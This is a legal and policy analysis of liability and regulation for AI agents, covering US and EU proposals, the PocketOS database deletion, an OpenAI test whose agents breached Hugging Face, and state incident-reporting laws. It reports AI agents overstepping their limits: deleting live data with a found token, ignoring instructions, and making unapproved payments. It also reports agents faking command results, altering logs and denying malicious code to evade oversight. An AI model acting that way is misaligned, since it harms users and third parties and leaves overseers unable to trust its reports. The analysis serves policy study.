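On 7 October 2026 Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), as Targeted News Service reported. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These suits would be for damages, and Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face and the florist are both third parties. PocketOS was using the agent that wiped its database, so a law written for third parties would probably help it less.

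Developers would still have defenses under a strict liability rule. In other strict liability cases, defendants can show that they did not cause the harm, or ask the court to reduce the award because the victim was careless. An AI law must also specify what happens when the user intended the harm, as when a criminal tells an agent to steal.

Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make developers liable for some of an agent's conduct, whatever precautions they had taken. The injured person would have to prove that the conduct would be a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or fraud) if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any business that adapted the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

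Hugging Face would have a simple claim under this rule. A person who broke into its servers would have committed a tort, and OpenAI was running its own agents, with no outside user or business involved. The florist's claim would be harder. A human technician who wiped a shared data store would probably be liable for negligence, but the software firm that wrote the scaffold could have foreseen mistaken deletions. She would therefore have to sue that firm and prove it was careless before the strict rule could help her.

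SB 358 also covers torts that require a particular state of mind, such as fraud, where the defendant must know that a statement is false. The court would presume that an agent had whatever state of mind a judge or jury would infer from the same conduct in a human, unless the developer could rebut this. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's agent denied that its code was malicious and altered the record to match. A court would have little trouble inferring that a human who did this knew the denial was false, so it would presume the same of the agent without having to decide whether the agent really knew anything.

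### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in one respect. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

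The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This makes the directive less strict than Weil's rule, under which the agent's conduct would be enough. But the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it might be for a person trying to explain why an agent deleted something.

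Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control was not enough to discover the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and EU countries can limit it for some kinds of product.

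A developer might argue that no science could have predicted that its agent would delete a particular file. This seems unlikely to work for familiar failures, because the defect is the tendency to delete things without permission, which developers have themselves warned about. The defence may be more useful when an agent does something of a kind nobody has seen before. Even then it could soon stop applying, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers still controls the product and has to keep up with new research.

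A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under the directive because it is not a natural person and it used its servers and data for business. The July attack also came before the directive applied. Most of the attack came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. The directive covers products that a company develops for its own use, but only after the company puts them into service in the EU, and a research test in the United States would hardly qualify. An individual Hugging Face user could not claim just because an agent copied private data, since the directive requires the data to be destroyed or corrupted.

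It would help consumers. If an agent sold in 2027 deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim compensation. In the bookshop case, the florist could not recover the value of her business records, but a customer who lost private data stored in an account with her might.

The closest American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing, and the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all sue. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a plaintiff could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design was available, but could also establish a claim in other ways. Like the directive, the Act is better suited to a faulty product in a customer's hands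 than to an AI system's escape from a laboratory.

### Harm larger than the developer's assets

Strict liability deters only as far as the defendant can pay. A developer with $50 billion loses the same amount whether its agent causes $50 billion of harm or $1 trillion, because it goes bankrupt either way. It therefore has too little reason to guard against the larger disaster. Weil accepts this and adds that a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working courts to collect the money.

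His solution is to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. He imagines an agent that recruits people for a clinical trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. The jury divides that sum among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

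Under present law, courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, since punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little. The constitutional limit would be harder to remove, because a statute cannot overrule it.

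A more basic difficulty is estimating the risk. In a case about the Hugging Face attack, a jury that put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a million would award $1 million, while a jury that put it at one in a thousand would award $1 billion. Expert witnesses could probably defend either figure. Weil replies that a regulator would need the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and would have to make it before anything had gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from the failure. That is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but a company would still have to plan for both awards.

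The calculation also works only if near misses reliably lead to lawsuits. If one deployment in ten with this risk ended in court, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that his method fails when such near misses are unlikely. The method could also mean that fewer of them are discovered. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by searching its own records, and a company that might owe an extra $1 billion for each discovery would have a strong reason not to search. Punitive damages of this size would need to come with a duty to report incidents.

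### Risks that insurers may not cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as models gain dangerous abilities. An insurer would want evidence of safety before issuing a policy, and a developer that could not find an affordable one would have to persuade its investors to put up the money or keep the system off the market. The requirement would restrain companies that were too optimistic about their own products and stop developers from placing risky work in subsidiaries with no assets. Weil admits that the requirement is partly a form of regulation.

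Insurers may not be ready for this role. They usually set premiums from past claims, and there are few claims involving agents. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the unpredictable ways models fail are making foreseeability and causation difficult for insurers. If they refused cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on every company too small to insure itself. Weil would have the costs begin when a developer deploys a system, but OpenAI never deployed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the requirement would have to start with testing to cover a case like that.

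The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to buy insurance and limited their liability, leaving the public to bear most of the cost of any accident that exceeded the limit. Weil thinks this would be a mistake for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, so limiting liability there does less damage to safety. With AI, he argues, nobody can write such rules, and developers need the threat of the largest losses to keep them looking for solutions. However, no insurance policy would cover a trillion-dollar loss, so the public would bear most of it under his system too. His system could still change how much developers pay before such a loss happens.

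### Useful agents that strict liability might remove

Critics worry that developers facing unlimited claims would hold back products that do more good than harm. Weil answers that strict liability discourages an activity only when its risks exceed its benefits, as with the 100,000 repairs that were not worth their full cost.

This is true only if the developer can charge for the benefits. Suppose each repair also brings $2 of benefit to people who pay nothing for it, such as shoppers who can log in to the bookshop again. The repairs that customers valued at $4.50 are then worth $6.50, more than their full cost of $5, but strict liability would still eliminate them. Weil replies that the government should subsidise such benefits directly, rather than let developers leave accident victims to bear the costs. He is right that it would be strange for the victims to provide the subsidy. But Congress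 is more likely to fund medical research than database repairs, so some useful work would probably disappear.

Competition with China is the more common worry in Congress. At the September hearing that Roll Call covered, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the country must continue to innovate and not fall behind. A strict American rule could apply to Chinese developers whose agents hurt Americans, but collecting the money would be difficult. Weil acknowledges this and suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

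### Small firms and open-weight developers

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, fears that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A large company can keep lawyers in every state and absorb a $10 million award that would close a start-up. In his 2025 article, Weil replies that strict liability leaves companies little to comply with, since they need no paperwork to show that they were careful. That would help with a start-up's legal costs, but a large award could still close it.

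The model bill on catastrophic harm exempts start-ups, deployers and university researchers. According to a summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), only the few companies that train or control frontier models would be liable. This makes sense if only those models can cause a catastrophe. It makes less sense for smaller losses, because the florist loses just as much when the agent that deleted her records belongs to a small company.

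Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they cannot monitor the copies, withdraw them or stop a user from removing the safeguards. Many charge nothing, so they cannot raise the price to cover accidents. Strict liability for every copy might end open releases of capable models, which would also harm safety in some ways. For example, Hugging Face turned to a freely downloadable model to analyse the attack after commercial models refused to help.

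Supporters can reply that a developer who gives up control of a dangerous model chose to do so, and that strangers should not pay for that choice. Existing proposals offer various compromises. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a business that builds the software into its own product is liable for the result. A separate product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute would release the developer from liability if someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Since people predictably strip safeguards from open models, that exception might not often protect developers.

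Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a bioweapon. But he does not think liability can cover every effect of an open release. If the release helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe system, no court would make Meta pay for the harm. He accepts that direct regulation of open models may be necessary for effects like these.

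## The view that blame should be divided between developer, deployer and user

In a developer's own test, one company trains the model, runs it and decides what it can access. In ordinary use, different companies do these jobs, and when an agent causes harm, several of them may have been able to prevent it. Some legal scholars therefore want to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The PocketOS deletion is a good case for trying this approach because two of the companies involved published detailed accounts of it.

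### The deletion at PocketOS

Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the car rental software company PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS had created an access key, or token, for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage volumes. The agent found and used the token, and wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy it was working on.

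On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway recovered the lost data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. For more than a day before that, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The lasting harm was therefore mostly a weekend of disruption and emergency work, much of it at rental firms that had no dealings with Anysphere or Anthropic.

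Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete power over a customer's account. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admitted that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens restricted the holder to one workspace or project, but Abdelwahab does not say that they restricted what the holder could do inside it. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

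The two also differ on backups. Crane understood from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume wiped its backups too. Abdelwahab said that Railway kept separate copies off site in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

Crane's claim that the agent broke explicit safety rules needs some qualification. The agent's confession quotes a rule against guessing and a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. But the agent deleted a cloud volume, which is not a git operation. PocketOS may have had other rules, but nobody has published one that plainly forbade the deletion. The confession is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading it as a sign of understanding.

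| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done | What it said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's training | Trained the model to ask before any irreversible step | No public statement in that week's coverage |
| Anysphere | Cursor's standing instructions, filters and approval steps | Blocked the command or required approval for it | No public statement in that week's coverage |
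| Railway | The power of each token, the deletion process, the platform's backups | Delayed every deletion so that the customer could undo it | Blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, then changed its system |
| PocketOS | The task, its own project rules, the place where it kept the token | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup elsewhere | Blamed Cursor and Railway |

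Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted the silence from Cursor and Anthropic. Others blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, quotes Crane's answer: "Didn't give it access, it found it".

### The party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply

One approach is to put the loss on whichever of these companies could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It differs from negligence, under which several parties can be careless at once.

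Suppose the bookshop's agent creates an expected loss of $1,000 a year for the florist. The software firm could prevent it for $50 by adding an automatic backup, the florist for $400 by keeping her own copies, and the bookshop's owner for $600 by paying a technician to check the agent's access. Each precaution costs less than $1,000, so a court that looked at each party separately might call all three careless. But if all three acted, they would spend $1,050 to prevent a $1,000 loss. Calabresi's principle puts the whole loss on the software firm, which then has a reason to spend the $50, and the others don't need to spend anything on precautions.

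A court will rarely know these costs. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) that it could instead ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. This test rules out the florist, who does not know that the agent exists.

Under this principle, responsibility for the PocketOS incident falls first on Railway. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but a deletion request from a program took effect immediately. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the delay to requests from programs, which suggests that the precaution took little effort, and that one change protected every customer. Railway could answer that its customers' automated scripts had long relied on requests taking effect at once. But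 it was also inviting customers to connect agents to its platform, so it had reason to reconsider what an unsupervised program could do.

PocketOS could also easily have stored the token somewhere safer and kept a recent backup with another company. Crane says he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do, and Railway was better placed to know. The lack of a separate backup is harder to excuse, because by Crane's own account Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would delete its backups.

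Prevention would have been harder for Anysphere. Cursor works with thousands of outside services and cannot easily recognise every destructive request. Asking users to approve every request would remove much of the reason for using an agent. But Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop actions that would "alter or destroy production environments". If Anysphere advertises this precaution, it can hardly argue that providing it was too difficult.

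Anthropic probably had the most expensive task, since nobody knows how to train a model that always asks before doing something irreversible. But even an imperfect improvement would have protected customers of every product built on the model. Anthropic looks like the wrong party to hold liable if a court considers only the PocketOS deletion, but better training might be the cheapest precaution if the court considers the thousands of services that would otherwise each have to prepare for careless agents. The principle does not specify which comparison a court should make, and the choice could determine who pays.

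Another awkward point is that the first company the principle points to is not a developer, deployer or user of the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) deals with this by adding a fourth party, the platform on which an agent acts. It would make the agent's provider primarily responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, the platform for careless security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. In the PocketOS case, this would probably divide the loss between Anysphere and Railway.

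### Ignored instructions, disabled approvals and wide access rights

Small changes to the facts would change who should bear the loss. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent in capital letters not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team admitted that the feature meant to enforce such limits had a critical bug. That user had taken the easiest precaution available, so Anysphere should bear most of any loss. PocketOS would have a similar argument if it had plainly told its agent never to delete a volume.

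However, Crane himself writes that standing instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement has to happen elsewhere. A software company that knows this should not rely on a sentence of instructions to protect its only copy of a database, though the bookshop's owner could reasonably expect more from her instructions.

Agents often ask for approval before a risky step, and many products let users switch these requests off. The published accounts do not establish whether PocketOS had done so. If it had, after a clear warning about deletions, its share of the blame should rise. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and would treat a user's deliberate evasion of a developer's sound safeguards as an unforeseeable act that can relieve the developer of liability. That seems right for someone who breaks a safeguard, but not for someone who uses a setting the product offers, because the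 seller knows that people will use it. The rental firms had no say in the setting, so PocketOS's consent should not reduce what they can recover.

When an agent's access rights are far too wide, a court needs to know who made them so. An owner who gives an agent full access to save time has accepted an obvious risk. PocketOS, however, had made its token for a small job, and by both companies' accounts Railway's process did little to show how much access the token gave. Crane's reply that the agent "found" its access is a weaker argument, because an agent that can read a company's files can use any token in them, and a software company should expect it to look.

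### Liability by the record of the interaction

All these variations depend on what the user said, what the agent did and who approved it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts divide liability by reading the log of the interaction. They would find the harmful step and ask four questions about it:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
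3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without confirmation?

Yao applies this to the case of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved it as a means.

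For cases like this, Yao borrows from the law on independent contractors. A client who asks for a result but leaves the method to the contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Nobody can sue an agent, so the liability would move to the developer or deployer that let it make large commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent unlimited authority to pay would share the blame.

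Yao says that an agent has drifted if no chain connects the harmful step to the user's goal. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. At the other extreme, if a person controlled each step, the AI was only a tool and ordinary product law applies.

The PocketOS deletion would probably count as an unapproved means, because the agent was trying to clear an obstacle to its task. The answer to the third question is unclear, because the token technically permitted the deletion but nobody had issued it for that purpose. Yao's approach would direct attention to Anysphere and Anthropic and away from PocketOS, while the cheapest-preventer principle points to Railway. They differ largely because a log of a user's exchange with an agent contains little about how a cloud provider designed its tokens.

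The companies that might have to pay usually control the log, so Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whichever company controlled the logging. This would discourage companies from recording too little, but the agent also writes part of the record. It may describe an unexpected action as a step towards the user's goal. It may also fake command results, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Judges would do better to rely on the commands an agent ran than on the reasons it gave.

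Yao concedes that nobody has tested the approach against real court decisions and that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they stop reading them. If they do, a log of their approvals would make them look more responsible than they were.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known early decision about a deployer's responsibility concerned a chatbot, not an agent. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

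In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer the fare difference, about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline also pointed out that another page on its site gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

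The ruling does not bind other courts, and it rests on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It is mainly useful as a model for the first stage of a claim. Moffatt did not need to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. PocketOS's customers could similarly start with PocketOS, the company they paid. Blycha and colleagues add that deployers ought to know about the danger of unauthorised and irreversible actions from published incidents.

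### Contract terms that shift the loss

A deployer that compensates its customers may want to recover the money from the developer, but their contract may prevent this. Business software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees the buyer paid over the previous year. If the bookshop's owner pays the software firm $600 a year and the firm's agent destroys $50,000 worth of her records, she could recover at most $600 under such a limit.

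Another common term, an indemnity, can shift the cost of a stranger's claim to the user. The florist has signed nothing, so she can sue the software firm for her full loss. But if the bookshop's owner has agreed to cover claims that outsiders bring against the firm, the firm can recover that money from the owner. The owner then bears the whole loss, however the court divided the blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, treat the split between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contracts, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That is reasonable for their example, Microsoft's use of an OpenAI model in its Bing chatbot, but much less so for a bookshop that clicks "accept" on standard terms.

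### How the AI LEAD Act would divide liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would restrict these terms. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm under the Act or state law, and courts could not enforce a term that did so. The same rule would cover the terms and conditions that developers and deployers set for users. A limit of $600 on a $50,000 loss looks unreasonable, but judges would decide that under the bill. The bill also does not specifically mention indemnities.

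The bill puts most liability on developers. A claimant could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or its sale in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is a form of strict liability.

A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay and then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give businesses a reason to avoid models from developers that might disappear.

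Anysphere would have trouble claiming to be only a deployer, since the bill counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer. The bill also defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would weaken the argument that nobody planned the deletion. The description of guardrails in Cursor's documentation might count as an express promise. Railway would probably fall outside the bill, though the bill defines an AI system broadly enough that a lawyer could try to argue otherwise.

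The bill has two gaps that would matter in a case like this one. A deployer that carelessly leaves a powerful token in a file has neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it, so a victim would have to rely on state law. The bill also refers to harm to businesses but lists only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general as able to sue, so PocketOS and the rental firms might have no claim of their own. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, so Congress could correct this.

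### Whether everyone can blame someone else

Critics of divided responsibility worry that each party will blame the next until the victim gives up. The PocketOS case began this way, with Crane blaming Cursor and Railway, and Railway blaming the customer's AI. A rental firm that had to prove each company's exact share of the blame might spend more on lawyers than it had lost.

The usual reply is that the law can impose joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover in full from one party, which then claims from the others. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate it with a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. If each defendant owes only its own share and B has no money, the victim receives $1,000 from A. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from A alone. A can then claim $98,000 from B, so A bears the loss if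 B cannot pay.

This rule protects the victim but can be unfair to the companies. A wealthy developer with a tiny share of the fault might pay for nearly everything, which comes close to making developers pay for other people's carelessness. The defence of the rule is that someone must bear the loss when one company at fault has no money, and the company that pays was at least partly to blame. The victim must still prove that at least one company that can pay was at fault.

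Many American states apply the rule only to a defendant with at least half of the fault, or more than half. This works badly for agents because so many parties can share the fault. Suppose a jury finds Railway 40% responsible for a rental firm's loss, Anysphere 30%, PocketOS 20% and Anthropic 10%. None reaches half, so the firm must collect four separate payments, and it loses the share of any company that cannot pay. In 2026 Colorado passed a law that divides liability by relative fault for one type of claim, discrimination by automated decision systems.

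Juries may also divide fault in ways that hurt victims. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases that included a loss of data. At first, 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the victim, the deployer and the user. In 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Real jurors, who hear evidence and argue with one another, might divide fault differently. Any fault that moves to the victim reduces the award, and a few states refuse compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

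Nguyen and colleagues suggest the narrow remedy of applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, even in states that have otherwise limited it. The AI LEAD Act does not clearly do this. It would make a developer and deployer who both contributed "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The words "jointly and severally liable" let a victim collect full damages from either company, but the rest of the phrase appears to limit each company's liability to its own share. The sponsors' summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, leaves out the limiting words.

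## The view that regulators should set duties before harm occurs

Courts apply liability rules only after someone has suffered a loss. Supporters of regulation think this is too late for AI agents. A developer can pay to rebuild servers, but no payment helps a patient who dies because an agent shut down a hospital's equipment. Victims may also decide not to sue, and a modest award does little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

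Supporters of this view want regulators to set duties of conduct, which require a company to take particular steps, such as keeping a log. A company that fails to do so can face a penalty even if its agents harm nobody.

Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing a company's conduct after harm occurs stops being an effective way to manage risk once AI systems act on their own. But they point out that regulation, like negligence law, usually assumes a company can foresee and control the risks it creates. A rule requiring developers to prevent foreseeable harm would restart the argument about what OpenAI could have foreseen. The duties best suited to agents are therefore those a company can carry out without predicting what an agent will do. For example, the software firm behind the bookshop's agent could have made a backup before every deletion, even though it could not have known about the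 florist.

### What companies would have to do

Proposals for such duties come from several laws, bills and witnesses, and no single text contains them all. Seven come up most often.

A duty to contain tests would require a developer to close off a test environment before starting and check that it stays closed. California's SB 53 comes closest to this. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law lets each company decide how well sealed a test should be. Cameron's *The five-day gap* adds that OpenAI, Hugging Face and a supplier of software for OpenAI's test environment each controlled part of the boundary that failed in July. None of them was responsible for the whole boundary.

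A duty to limit permissions would require that an agent have only the access its task needs, which might have saved PocketOS's database. Such a rule would fit naturally in the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for deploying agents securely.

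The same bill's standards would explain how to keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and monitor those actions continuously, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The bill also calls on companies to keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents. Roll Call reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research went further at the September Senate hearing, recommending compulsory evaluations while a model is in development and internal use, and the preservation of agents' chain of thought. His proposal would have applied to OpenAI's July test, which the company did not monitor by default.

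A company must also be able to stop an agent. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to build the means to do so.

The sixth duty is to notify the people affected. Cameron shows why notification matters to a victim. Hugging Face had to deal with the police and assess its customers' exposure without knowing whether its attacker was a criminal gang, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. A victim's insurance cover and its legal deadlines for notifying others may depend on who the attacker was. But OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until 20 July and could not have told Hugging Face much sooner than it did, so a duty to notify achieves little without a duty to monitor.

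The last duty is to repair the damage. For the German wiki, this would have meant removing the thousands of posts that a volunteer had to remove instead. A White House task force has demanded that companies repair the harm their models do, but the state laws on frontier AI contain no such duty.

### The reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states require developers of frontier models, which their laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report serious incidents to the government. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

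| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
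| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York bill (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company gains less by delaying a firm conclusion.

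The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the three to use outside auditors. The auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must give them the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. They will check whether the company has complied with the law's transparency requirements, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

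The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. The smallest developer that California can fine has just over $500 million in revenue and would pay at most about 0.2% of that for one violation.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

California's law was the only one in force in July 2026, but all three define a "critical safety incident" the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face attack and concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

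The definition covers four kinds of incident. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The second is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. None of these three applies to the July attack, which injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

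The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the models' behavior might have qualified as deception, but that public reports did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they did. The August reports showed that agents had faked command results and altered logs. OpenAI could still argue that breaking through a restriction is not deception. It could also argue that the faked results were meant to fool the test's scoring program rather than the company, though the altered logs are harder to explain this way.

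The next part concerns the purpose of the test. OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business. Arnold and Llerena think this part is arguably met, and their view is hard to rebut.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest part. The laws list an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe might happen, so the attack was of the right type. But Arnold and Llerena think it was too far removed from mass injury or $1 billion in damage, and they note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm to some degree. A regulator might answer that hundreds of agents joining an attack on one company is new evidence of what they could do to a power grid. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have rejected it.

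Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the attack fell below the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it. But in November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed the attack on a lack of safeguards (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)).

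Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition doesn't require a developer to report anything until an investigation has established whether a model was deceptive or what it reveals about catastrophic risk. They would make companies report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

A wider definition would not have helped Hugging Face much. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report under New York's deadline and until 4 August under California's. It made its public statement on 21 July. A report to the state need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. California exempts these reports from its public records law. The wider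 definition might have mattered more for the German wiki, since OpenAI officials had known about that incident for weeks before outsiders revealed it.

### Reporting in the European Union

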